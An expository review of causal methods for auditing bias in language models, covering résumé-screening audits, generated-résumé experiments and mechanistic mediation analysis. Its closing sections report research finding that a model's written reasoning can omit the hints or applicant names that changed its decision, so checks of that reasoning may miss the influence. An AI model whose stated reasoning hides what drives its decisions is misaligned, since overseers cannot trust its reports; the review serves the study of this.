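When the model also generates the mediators, its stories can contain hidden causes of their own. In another of the paper's examples, a woman called Sophia has a degree in environmental science, works part-time in an outdoor-gear shop and smokes marijuana with friends. If the model started from an outdoorsy character, that could have influenced both her income and her marijuana use, but the table does not record it. A model might also generate a person's sex to fit a salary already in the story, and Plečko acknowledges that the framework does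 not cover this reverse order.

A different diagram would change the results for both the survey and the model. The salary diagram includes the type of employer but not occupation, so the direct effect of 10.4 points includes any pay difference due to men and women doing different jobs. Adding occupation to W could turn much of the direct effect into an indirect one. A model that seemed to exaggerate the direct effect might then be found to exaggerate how differently men and women choose their jobs.

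### Does a story reveal how a model would decide?

Plečko calls the generated mechanisms the model's "beliefs". This assumes that if a model estimates that 30% of some group use marijuana, about 30% of its stories about that group will mention it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%, and it answered A in all 200 separate runs. But when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single answer, it gave 70% and 30%. In three model families, the versions trained to follow instructions were worse at sampling from a distribution than their pretrained counterparts. All ten of Plečko's models have had such training.

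This kind of collapse could hide a difference between groups or greatly exaggerate it. If a model's estimated rates of use were 10% for one group and 40% for another, it might write only non-users for both. If they were 45% and 55%, it might write only non-users for one group and only users for the other. The effect may be milder in stories because they leave more room for variation than one-letter answers.

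An auditor could check this by asking the model directly for the probability for each survey row and recalculating the effects. Plečko and colleagues used questions of this kind with the same three surveys, among others. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that the distributions that models describe tend to be closer to human data than the ones they simulate.

Even accurate estimates would not determine how a model judges someone. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimate whether a man or a woman who had just performed surgery was the doctor or the nurse. The models combined base rates with the new information about as well as people do. But they condemned the competence and morality of a hypothetical person who had reasoned the same way, and more strongly than human participants had. A model might therefore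 use a group difference when it writes a story but avoid it in a decision that looks like a test of fairness.

Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, compared stories with answers more directly. They took passages about two people from different social groups and hid who did what by calling them "one" and "the other". Ten models continued the stories, and GPT-4 then identified which person each model had cast in which role. Every model followed stereotypes more often than it went against them. Yet the models with more biased stories did not give more biased answers to multiple-choice questions about similar passages. The two measures had no detectable relationship in English and a slightly negative one in Korean. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, also found no correspondence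 between simple bias tests and longer texts such as bedtime stories.

The stage at which the model supplies only the outcome is closest to an employer's real decision, because the applicant's background is already in the prompt. Gemma's reversal did not appear at that stage. The reversal matters more for someone who uses a model to invent people, for example to create synthetic survey respondents or training data. To find out whether Gemma would treat real minority applicants differently, an auditor would have to give it the same survey rows and ask for the decision. Average scores might still not be enough, since *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024) found that average gaps do not reliably predict which groups lose out when places are limited.

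## What do causal audits of résumé screening find?

A name-swap test changes only the name on a résumé, so it can't measure how much of a gap comes from differences between the careers of the men and women who apply. To measure that, an auditor needs applicants whose gender, age, education and names are correlated as they are in the population. Collections of real résumés rarely record gender or race, so Yu and colleagues built a pool of applicants from official statistics and had language models score them.

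### Applicants built from statistics

PopResume contains 60,884 invented résumés from five US occupations: 17,632 nurses, 16,188 elementary and middle school teachers, 13,370 software developers, 7,784 accountants and auditors, and 5,910 construction labourers. The gender, race, age, home state and education on each résumé come from a respondent to the 2023 American Community Survey who was aged 18 to 44 and worked in that occupation.

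That survey does not record years of experience, so Yu and colleagues predicted them with a model fitted to a second household survey and added random variation. They drew first names from Social Security records for people of the same gender and age, and surnames from census figures for each race. They then used fixed rules to turn each profile into a résumé with fictional schools and employers.

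The rules for generating résumés help the causal analysis because each résumé depends only on the profile and random filler, so unrecorded factors such as family connections cannot improve both an applicant's experience and the score. But the résumés lack career breaks, personal writing styles and much else that distinguishes real men's applications from women's. The pool also represents people who already have these jobs, who may differ from applicants.

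The models received a job description and a résumé and returned a score from 0 to 100. Four models read the résumés as text and four read them as images. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model from 2025, was in both groups. The image models scored each résumé with and without an artificial photo of the applicant, which made three formats in total. With five occupations, two protected attributes (gender and race) and four models per format, there were 120 cases.

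### How the audit splits the total effect

B stands for qualifications, here education and years of experience, and R for proxies, here name and home state. Yu and colleagues take women as the baseline, so in their results a positive number favours men. The three parts are

direct = E[Y(men, B(women), R(women))] − E[Y(women)]

qualifications = ½ (E[Y(men)] − E[Y(men, B(women), R(men))]) + ½ (E[Y(men, B(men), R(women))] − E[Y(men, B(women), R(women))])

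proxies = ½ (E[Y(men)] − E[Y(men, B(men), R(women))]) + ½ (E[Y(men, B(women), R(men))] − E[Y(men, B(women), R(women))])

Each half is an average over the two possible orders of changing qualifications and proxies. The parts add up to the total effect, E[Y(men)] − E[Y(women)]. This effect has no spurious part because both of its averages cover the whole pool, with ages and races unchanged.

Some of these averages combine men's and women's characteristics. For example, the average score of applicants judged as men, with men's qualifications but women's names and states, is

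E[Y(men, B(men), R(women))] = Σ E[Y | men, b, r, z] · P(b | men, r, z) · P(r | women, z) · P(z)

Yu and colleagues estimate the factors with ensembles of decision trees because there are so many combinations of values. They fit the trees on four fifths of the data and apply them to the remaining fifth, rotating until each fifth has been held out. As in Plečko's estimator, they then correct the result with a weighted sum of the prediction errors. They repeat the analysis on 500 resampled datasets and call an effect significant if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

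### Five patterns

Yu and colleagues sort the results into five patterns. One case can fit several of them.

| Pattern | Condition | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on résumés that don't show the attribute | Direct effect significant | 49 of 80 |
| Cancellation | Direct and indirect effects significant with opposite signs, total not significant | 6 of 120 |
| Qualifications only | Qualifications significant, direct effect and proxies not | 6 of 120 |
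| Proxies only | Proxies significant, direct effect and qualifications not | 6 of 120 |
| Mixed | Qualifications and proxies both significant | 53 of 120 |

The 80 cases in the first row are those without photos. An auditor who looked only at the total would find nothing wrong in the six cases of cancellation.

Gemini's scores for accountants, in the text format, show how much the split can matter. The total effect is 1.076 points in favour of men. The direct effect is 5.251, the effect through proxies −6.207 and the effect through qualifications 2.032:

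5.251 − 6.207 + 2.032 = 1.076

If the figures are taken literally, Gemini adds five points for being a man, subtracts six for a man's name and address, and adds two for men's education and experience. An employer could perhaps defend the last adjustment as job-related, but would have trouble defending the other two, which are much larger.

### Can a model favour men directly without seeing their gender?

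Yu and colleagues attribute the direct effects to models inferring an applicant's gender from details such as the name or education and then using it in the score. Models may well do this, but if Gemini infers from "Emily" that the applicant is a woman, gender affects the score through the name, and the formulas should count that influence under proxies rather than as a direct effect.

A stronger reason for doubt is that the true direct effect of gender is zero, regardless of any gender bias in Gemini. A model that receives only text cannot respond to an unstated gender once the whole text is fixed, and in PopResume gender affects the text only through the name, state, education and experience.

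The estimate of 5.251 can still arise because the calculation does not use the details that Gemini read. To keep it stable, Yu and colleagues grouped them:

- First names became male-typical, female-typical or neutral, with a cut-off of 75%, and also young, middle, old or neutral by the age they suggest.
- Surnames became Asian, Black, white or neutral.
- States became four regions.
- Seven levels of education became three, so that associate's and bachelor's degrees count as the same.

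As with "Jordan" and "Taylor", differences within a group can then appear as a direct effect. For example, a larger share of men than women in the middle education group may have bachelor's degrees, which Gemini was shown and may have favored. Grouping names creates a similar problem, because most women in the female-typical group have names that parents give almost only to girls, while the few men in it mostly have names close to the group's cut-off.

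Lost detail alone would probably not produce five points. Poor overlap could contribute more, because the formula requires the scores of men with women's names, and there are very few. If the pool has 3,000 male accountants and one in 200 has a female-typical name, fifteen men would have to stand in for nearly all the women. The decision trees have to extrapolate from other men, and the correction gives great weight to the prediction errors for those fifteen.

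### What happens if the direct effect is an error

Yu and colleagues do not offer this explanation, but it can be roughly checked against their figures. Two averages in the formulas require men with women's names, one with women's qualifications and one with men's. If the estimator overestimates both by the same amount, the direct effect is too high by that amount and the proxy effect is too low by that amount. The qualifications effect does not change because the errors cancel, and the total effect does not change because it uses neither average.

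Since the true direct effect is zero, the error for Gemini would be 5.251. Adding it back to the proxy effect gives −0.956. The last column of the table lists this sum for all four text models on accountants.

| Model | Total | Direct | Qualifications | Proxies | Proxies if the direct effect is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.337 | 3.365 | 2.021 | −3.048 | 0.317 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.388 | 0.972 | −0.108 | 1.524 | 2.496 |
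| GPT-4o mini | 1.179 | 2.217 | 1.589 | −2.627 | −0.410 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1.076 | 5.251 | 2.032 | −6.207 | −0.956 |

Gemini would then favour women's names and addresses by about one point and men's qualifications by two. This result is much less dramatic and easier to reconcile with the name-swap studies in which recent models slightly favoured women. The correction is only approximate. If the two errors differed by a point, half a point would shift between qualifications and proxies.

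The signs of the effects across the whole audit also suggest an error of this kind. The direct and indirect effects share one average, which is added in the direct effect and subtracted in the indirect effect, so an error in it pushes them in opposite directions. For gender, both effects are significant in 30 cases, and they have opposite signs in 26 of these. For race, both are significant in 24 cases, and only 13 have opposite signs. Surnames reveal race much less reliably than first names reveal gender, so the overlap is better for race and the errors should be smaller.

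Models could also have real opposing effects, but in the 80 cases without photos the true direct effect is zero. If the intervals worked as intended, about four of those 80 would exclude zero by chance, but 49 did. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their method recovers a known bias, and suggest testing it on models with a bias injected through names or education. The cases without photos already provide part of such a test, because the correct direct effect is known.

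An auditor could easily check Gemini's published effect of −6.207 without an estimator. They could replace the names and states on the accountants' résumés with ones drawn for the other gender at the same age and race, then score the résumés again. If scores changed by about one point instead of six, most of the published effect would be an artefact.

### How much cancellation is left?

The same correction changes the six cases in which effects seemed to cancel. For example, Mistral's scores for construction labourers had a direct effect of −2.429 and a proxy effect of 2.428. If the direct effect is an error, the proxy effect disappears too, leaving only an effect of a quarter of a point through qualifications.

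GPT-4o mini's scores for software developers still contain large, opposing effects after the direct effect is set to zero. The published effects are −0.881 direct, −0.778 through proxies and 1.625 through qualifications, for a total of −0.034. With the direct effect at zero, the effect through proxies becomes −1.659 and the effect through qualifications stays at 1.625, so a preference for women's names nearly cancels a reward for men's qualifications. An auditor who checked only the total would miss both. In the other five cases, no remaining effect is larger than a third of a point.

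PopResume contains at least one convincing example of cancellation, but probably fewer than six. The 53 mixed cases also need rechecking, because their proxy effects come from the same calculation.

### Adding a photo

A photo can create a real direct effect. The formulas include it in neither the qualifications nor the proxies, so any influence it has by revealing gender counts as part of the direct effect.

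The clearest example is InternVL2-8B, a small open model, on construction labourers. When photos were added, the total effect went from 0.073 to 7.164 and the direct effect from 0.140 to 7.364. Poor overlap in names cannot explain the jump in the total effect, because estimating it only requires comparing men and women of the same age and race, and there are plenty of such applicants. However, an image generator produced the photos, and Yu and colleagues note that hairstyles, glasses and other features may have varied in ways they did not control, so the seven points are the effect of these particular pictures of men compared with these particular pictures of women.

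They report that photos noticeably increased the size of the direct effect in 8 of 20 pairs of cases. Some changes are harder to interpret. For GPT-4o on accountants, adding photos moved the direct effect from −1.150 to 0.385 but the total effect only from 0.288 to 0.391. The direct effect without photos should have been zero, so much of its change may come from the estimator.

### Résumés that a model both writes and judges

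PopResume's fixed rules describe men's and women's work in the same words. But many applicants now have a language model write their résumés, and that model may choose different words for men and women before another model judges the result. In *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, Elass (2024) and three colleagues at Bocconi University registered an experiment on both the writing and the judging. The results appeared in *PNAS* in November 2026.

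The researchers generated 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US labour market, 60 for each combination of occupation and model. *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026) lists the six models as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. The researchers varied only the job seeker's gender in the résumé-writing prompt. The models then rated the applicants and recommended salaries.

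To separate the two stages, the researchers also had models judge the same document with the gender label changed. Let S(g, h) be the average score of résumés that a model wrote for someone of gender g, when the judging model is told that the applicant's gender is h. Then

S(woman, woman) − S(man, man) = [S(woman, woman) − S(woman, man)] + [S(woman, man) − S(man, man)]

The first bracket is the effect of the label on the evaluation, with the documents fixed. The second is the effect of the generated content, with the label fixed. For example, if the average scores were 70 for men's résumés labelled as men's, 69 for women's résumés labelled as men's and 68 for women's résumés labelled as women's, the label and the content would each lower women's average score by one point.

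The middle average, S(woman, man), has the same form as the one that caused problems in PopResume. Here an experimenter can put either label on any résumé, so there is no need to find men who resemble women. This is possible because a generated résumé is a finished text that exists independently of the label. No experiment can do the same with a person's career. The order of the two steps can matter here too.

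Both stages contributed to the gap. In résumés for women, the models more often stressed friendliness and a willingness to help colleagues and take on extra duties. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender, a classifier still identified the intended gender from the wording 81% of the time. Deleting the name would therefore not make such a résumé anonymous. The classifier's success doesn't prove that the judging models used the same clues, however.

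When the writing model received detailed information about education and experience, the differences in content shrank, but the differences in evaluation remained. Part of the content effect in the main experiment must therefore come from what the models made up when they had little information. A real applicant who supplies a full work history would probably lose less at the writing stage.

### An average of zero across occupations

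Men and women received almost the same average scores across all 98 occupations. Antipov reports that women scored about 2.7% lower in occupations where they hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, and had an advantage of about the same size where they hold more than 80%. These differences also cancel out, but across occupations instead of causal paths, and a path-specific analysis of the pooled data could miss them too.

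A small difference in scores can have a larger effect when a cut-off decides who is shortlisted. In simulated shortlisting for the occupations with the fewest women, a woman's chance of passing the first round was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's. The models also recommended salaries that were 1.6% lower for women on average. On a monthly salary of $5,000, that is a difference of about $79, rising to as much as about $186 in occupations with especially large pay gaps.

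Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School argues that this cancellation explains why earlier studies contradicted one another, in SMC España's collection of expert reactions, *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). It may explain some of the disagreement, since studies that sample different jobs would find different averages, but it can't explain all of it, because Wang and colleagues covered 177 occupations and still found a clear average advantage for women.

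PopResume does not show the same pattern either. For construction labourers, a job with very few women, GPT-4o mini and Gemini gave women higher scores in the text format, by 1.2 and 2.8 points, and the other two models showed no significant total effect. For nurses, three of the four models favoured men. Unlike the Bocconi audit, PopResume used older and mostly smaller models, signalled gender by name and included real differences in qualifications. The Bocconi result is therefore good evidence that an audit should look at each occupation separately, but weaker evidence about the occupations in which another model will disadvantage women.

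The form of the gender cue also affected the results in the Bocconi experiment. When names replaced the explicit labels, five of the six models still recommended lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, while GPT 5.4 recommended higher pay for them. Telling the models to be gender-neutral changed little, but telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to SMC España, far more than the original difference.

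### Four million real applications

All of these résumés are artificial, and no employer acted on the scores. Evidence from real hiring concerns outcomes. In May 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* summarised a study of 3.4 million people who sent 4 million applications to 1,700 job postings at 150 employers. One vendor's machine-learning models labelled each application "recommend" or "do not recommend", and the employer received the label. The summary does not describe these models as language models, so the results may not apply to a chatbot that reads résumés.

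The researchers applied the four-fifths rule to each position and found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied to positions where the tool's recommendations failed the rule for their group. If the tool had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most-recommended group, 40,000 more of their applications would have advanced.

When the researchers pooled all the positions, the adverse impact disappeared. Suppose the tool recommends 60% of Black and 40% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, but 20% of Black and 40% of white applicants for finance jobs. If equal numbers of Black and white applicants apply for each job, the pooled rate is 40% for both groups, even though Black applicants for finance jobs are half as likely as white applicants to be recommended. This is the reverse of the Berkeley admissions data, where a gap in the total mostly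 vanished within departments.

The ratios alone don't establish Stanford HAI's claims that these gaps are discrimination and that the tools increase racial bias. A position can fail the four-fifths rule because of a proxy for race, a qualification that fewer Black applicants have had the chance to gain, or a difference in age. The study does show that many positions would require a justification from the employer. Whether the vendor's tool widened racial gaps also depends on what would have happened without it, such as how the same employers' recruiters would have sorted the same applications.

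The vendor could look for the causes in two ways that an outside researcher with only the recommendations and the applicants' race cannot. It could rerun its models on the same applications with one input changed at a time, and it could calculate how much of each gap remains among applicants with the same job-related qualifications.

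## Can the mediators be found inside the model or in its written reasoning?

Rerunning a model with one input changed measures how much that input affects the decision, but not how the model reaches it. Researchers with access to the model's parameters can also change its intermediate steps. If they give one part of the network the activity it would have had for a man, while the prompt still describes a woman, they can measure how much of the difference in its decisions between men and women passes through that part. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can replace that text in the same way.

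### The nurse and the man

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, introduced this method with the prompt "The nurse said that". In their example, the model continues with "he" 3.1% of the time and with "she" 22.4% of the time. They measure bias by dividing the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it:

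Y(nurse) = 3.1 / 22.4 ≈ 0.14

A ratio of 1 would mean no preference. They then change "nurse" to "man", which raises "he" to 31.5% and lowers "she" to 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. The total effect of the edit is the proportional change:

total = Y(man) / Y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

The mediator can be a neuron, which is a single number in the list of activations for a word, or an attention head, a unit that determines how much each word draws on the others. To find out how much of the effect passes through one neuron, the researchers

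1. run "The man said that" and record the neuron's activity,
2. run "The nurse said that", but overwrite this one neuron with the recorded value and let the later layers recompute,
3. compare the new ratio with the original one.

This gives the indirect effect. For the direct effect they do the reverse, running the edited prompt with the neuron held at its original value. If H is the neuron's activity, then

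indirect = Y(nurse, H(man)) / Y(nurse) − 1

direct = Y(man, H(nurse)) / Y(nurse) − 1

If overwriting the neuron raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, for example, its indirect effect would be 0.5.

These are natural effects, like those used to divide a hiring gap into parts, but here they don't require an untestable cross-world assumption. Researchers can run both prompts through the same network, so they can measure Y(nurse, H(man)) in an ordinary experiment.

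### Ten heads out of 144

To study neurons, Vig and colleagues used 17 sentence templates and 169 professions in five versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. To study attention heads, they used sentences from WinoBias and a similar dataset. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model can continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). The edit changes "she" to "he".

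The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, overwriting ten heads had as large an effect as overwriting all of them, and the first six the researchers selected were in two middle layers. About 4% of the neurons were enough to match the effect of all of them. Nearly all of the total effect came from training, since on the profession sentences it was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random parameters.

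Some of the concentration is less surprising than it sounds. Ten attention heads can match the effect of all 144 partly because many of the others reduce it. More than half of the selected neurons were in the word embeddings, where the model first converts words into numbers, or in the layer after them. Replacing all the embedding numbers for "nurse" with those for "man" is the same as changing the word, so some embedding neurons had to matter.

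The total effect also combines a stereotype with ordinary knowledge of English. If a model had no stereotype about nurses, so that Y(nurse) was 1, but responded to "man" as before, its total effect would still be 13.1 / 1 − 1 = 12.1, because "he" is usually the right pronoun for a man. The neurons this method finds will therefore include some that a perfectly fair model would need.

### Images, and many components at once

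Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, applied the method to GLIP, a model that finds objects in photographs from a list of names. For each object, they measured how often GLIP reported it when it was not there, then added up the differences between photos of men and photos of women. The total was 1.434 on one large photo collection. The same comparison between randomly split groups gave 0.278 for photos of men and 0.359 for photos of women, so most of the 1.434 was not noise.

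Blanking out the people in the photos reduced the bias by 33%, whereas replacing "man" and "woman" with "person" in the text reduced it by 15%. Changing only the attention heads of the image encoder, the part that processes the picture, had about 53% of the effect of blanking out the people. The researchers conclude that images contribute more to the bias than text does. However, blanking out a person also removes clothes, posture and anything the person is holding, so the 33% is not the effect of gender alone. When they blended the features of each image with those of a face of the other gender, the bias fell by 22%.

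Testing components one at a time can miss groups that matter only together, and there are far too many groups to test them all. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, therefore give every component a dial m between 0 and 1:

activity = (1 − m) · own activity + m · activity from the edited prompt

An optimisation procedure adjusts all the dials at once to make the effect on the bias ratio as large as possible. It includes a penalty for using many components or leaving dials half-turned, and it stops when few enough components remain. The table compares this method with choosing the heads that have the largest individual effects. Both methods select 20% of the heads, and the figures are effects on WinoBias.

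| Model | Largest individual effects | Joint search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.111 | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.378 | 0.394 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.531 | 0.563 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.358 | 1.007 |

The joint search gains only 4% to 6% over the simple ranking for four of the five models, but it nearly triples the effect for Llama. Adding heads one by one and retesting after each addition did slightly better than the joint search on GPT-2 medium, but took 1,001 minutes instead of five.

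The search maximises the shift away from the stereotype rather than aiming for a ratio of 1, so it ranks a group of heads that reverses the stereotype above one that removes it. The method finds the components that can change a model's output the most, which may not be the ones that best explain its normal behaviour.

### A neuron is not a qualification

An auditor can ask whether an employer may use applicants' experience, but the question doesn't make sense for a neuron. Everything in a prompt, including qualifications that everyone agrees should count, affects the score through the network's activations.

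Suppose the company's model is scoring a woman's résumé, and an auditor replaces one attention head's activity with its activity on the résumé of a man of the same age. Her score rises by six points. The head could be passing on years of experience, of which the man has two more, or the gender that the name suggests. The indirect effect through the head is six points in either case, but an employer could defend only a difference based on experience. To tell which it is, the auditor has to change the name alone and then the experience alone, and see which edit changes the head's activity and the score. The auditor could have made these edits to the text without knowing about the head.

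One component can also serve both a permitted and a forbidden purpose. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) located a patient's gender in one middle layer of OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Overwriting the activity in that layer changed a patient with multiple sclerosis from a woman to a man in the case histories the model wrote, and left most other details unchanged. Multiple sclerosis is more common in women, so a diagnostic program may have good reason to use gender, but the same activity could also affect how much weight a model gives to a patient's pain.

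Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, asked models whether a photo showed a person of a stated gender and occupation, once with the person's real gender and once with the opposite one. A model without stereotypes should answer the two questions differently, because one description is right and the other is wrong. The effects they traced through each layer therefore include correct recognition of gender as well as bias.

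They also tested whether the layers with the largest indirect effects are the best places to reduce bias. In one model, they intervened on six layers and found a correlation of only 0.33 between a layer's indirect effect and the reduction in bias. Six layers are too few to estimate a correlation, but intervening on the layer with the second-largest indirect effect barely reduced bias, which is a clear counterexample. Locating components is probably most useful after text edits have isolated a forbidden effect, when developers want to know which internal directions to try editing.

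### Does another component take over?

Researchers often delete a component's contribution instead of replacing it with activity from another prompt. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers knocked out one attention layer, another layer increased its effect to compensate. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's raw score, but deleting the head lowers that score by only 0.2 because other parts of the network make up the remaining 0.3. A researcher who looked only at the drop in score would underestimate the head's contribution.

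One reply is that backup components usually compensate only in part. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) cites an estimate that they restore about 70% of the lost effect, and argues that the remaining 30% is normally still visible.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a more fundamental reply, which is that nothing takes over at all. They had four models judge whether statements were true, and varied the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most. At a dose λ of 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is absent, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later component followed a straight line:

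E(λ) = own + γ · λ

When γ is negative, the component opposes the main signal whenever that signal is present. In the numerical example, the head could add 0.5 while a later component, with γ = −0.3 and no contribution of its own, subtracts 0.3, for a total of 0.2. Deleting the head removes both effects, so the output falls by only 0.2. The later component has merely stopped subtracting, but it looks as if it had compensated for the deletion.

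Of 81 later components that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues chose components linked to words for truth and falsehood, so these shares may not hold for the whole network. The experiment also did not involve social groups. If the account is right, though, 0.2 is the correct answer for an auditor who wants to know what would happen without the head, and 0.5 is the head's own contribution before the rest of the network responds.

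Compensation is a greater danger when an auditor finds no effect. In one well-studied task, GPT-2 small has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to, and some backup heads seem unimportant until researchers knock out the main ones. If an auditor replaces a single head and sees no change, gender may still have an influence through heads of that kind.

### When the effects do not add up

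In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of individual neurons on the profession sentences sum to 4.0, but overwriting all the neurons together has an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons amplify one another. For attention heads, the sum was always within 11.3% of the joint effect.

The ratio scale could produce much of the difference for neurons. Suppose ten neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.6, regardless of the others. Each one alone has an effect of 0.6, so the individual effects sum to 6. Together they multiply the ratio by 1.6¹⁰, or about 110, for an effect of about 109. On a logarithmic scale, the individual effects would sum exactly to the joint effect. However, Vig and colleagues report that their results were robust to other measures of bias, including one based on logarithms, so the scale may not explain the whole difference.

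Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, describe a problem that affects even a single component. A researcher can start from the nurse prompt and give a head its activity for "man", or start from the man prompt and give the head its activity for "nurse". Both are supposed to measure the effect through the head. With plain differences instead of ratios, the two results differ by

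interaction = Y(man) − Y(man, H(nurse)) − Y(nurse, H(man)) + Y(nurse)

The same ambiguity arose in the hiring example in which experience helped men more than women.

The choice of method can change which heads look important. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by both methods, the rankings correlated at 0.996 on a task about singular and plural verbs, but at only 0.603 on a gender bias task. On another task in a larger GPT-2 model, the correlation was 0.10. Many heads have effects close to zero, so their order may mean little, but 0.603 is still well short of agreement.

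The researcher can run all four combinations in the formula and report the interaction. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also prove a bound on the interaction's size, and this bound shrinks as the activations for the two prompts become more similar. Edits that change a single name or pronoun should therefore give more reliable results than edits that rewrite a whole résumé. For groups of components, the researcher has to overwrite the whole group together, because adding up individual scores is not enough.

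### Activations that no prompt produces

Overwriting one neuron with its value from another prompt may produce a combination of values that never occurs when the model runs normally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a circle. Suppose a model's activity is a pair of numbers, and in normal use the point they define is always within a distance of 1 from the centre, (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal, but combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the normal range.

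In tests on real networks, three common intervention methods all moved activations away from the natural distribution. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute, but it is misleading if it activates a pathway that no real prompt would use, because the output may then change as the researcher expected for the wrong reason.

The experiment with medical case histories may be an example of this. Overwriting the layer with its activity for "male" changed the patient's gender only when the researchers multiplied that activity by at least two, and then it did so every time. This shows that the layer can control gender in the text, but it is less clear whether it does so at normal strength.

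One precaution is to stay within the range of activity that real prompts produce. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response was linear for doses between −1 and 1 and levelled off beyond that, so an experimenter who used only extreme doses would have misjudged the slope. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for unnatural activity when they search for the part of a representation to replace. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty brought the altered activity closer to the natural distribution without making the intervention less accurate. They describe the method as a first step, and it cannot guarantee that the remaining differences are harmless.

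### Written reasoning as a mediator

A model that reasons in writing generates a text C before its decision. Unlike a neuron, this text is readable, and a researcher can supply it as if the model had just written it. Take two résumés that differ only in the name. To measure the part of the name's effect that does not pass through the reasoning, the researcher holds the reasoning fixed and changes the name:

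direct = E[Y(Emily, C(Greg))] − E[Y(Greg)]

The converse design holds the name fixed and changes the reasoning:

through the reasoning = E[Y(Emily)] − E[Y(Emily, C(Greg))]

Suppose the model interviews Greg 60% of the time, Emily 50% of the time, and Emily 57% of the time when it continues from reasoning it wrote about Greg. Then three points of the ten-point gap are direct, and seven pass through the reasoning.

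The reasoning must not reveal the name, so the researcher has to replace names and pronouns in it with neutral words. The researcher also has to cut the reasoning off before its conclusion. If the text ends with "so I would not interview this applicant", the model will nearly always reject the applicant, whatever the name. The reasoning would then seem to mediate the whole effect, even if everything before the last sentence was irrelevant.

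Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) seem to have run the closest published experiment, in *Thought Branches*, using hints instead of names. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they picked a piece of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, added the first few sentences of that reasoning, and had the model continue from there 100 times.

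The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of this reasoning, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider, so no single sentence contained the error. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. A person or program checking the reasoning for one false or prejudiced sentence could easily miss this kind of influence.

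Macar and colleagues also studied résumés, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to decide whether to interview applicants for an information technology job. The résumés were identical except for the names, which suggested a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. They grouped similar sentences in the model's reasoning and found that the name changed how often some kinds appeared. Sentences that called the applicant overqualified were among those that most strongly led to rejection. On average, their appearance accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women's and white men's names.

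That percentage comes from a regression, not from moving reasoning between prompts. The regression compares runs that happened to contain a kind of sentence with runs that did not, and something earlier in the reasoning may have caused both the sentence and the decision. The result also covers only eight prompts, which the researchers chose because the model's answers to them varied. The test is worth repeating with the design they used for the hints.

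### Do models mention what changes their decisions?

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's written reasoning can leave out information that affected its answer. More recent studies have looked for such omissions in decisions about people.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for biases that a model's written reasoning leaves out. One language model reads a few applications and suggests features that might affect the decision, such as gender or a formal tone. Another writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without. The model under test then reasons in writing about each version and accepts or rejects it. The researchers report an unmentioned bias if the feature significantly changes the acceptance rate but appears in the reasoning as a factor in the decision in no more than 30% of the pairs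 where the two decisions differ.

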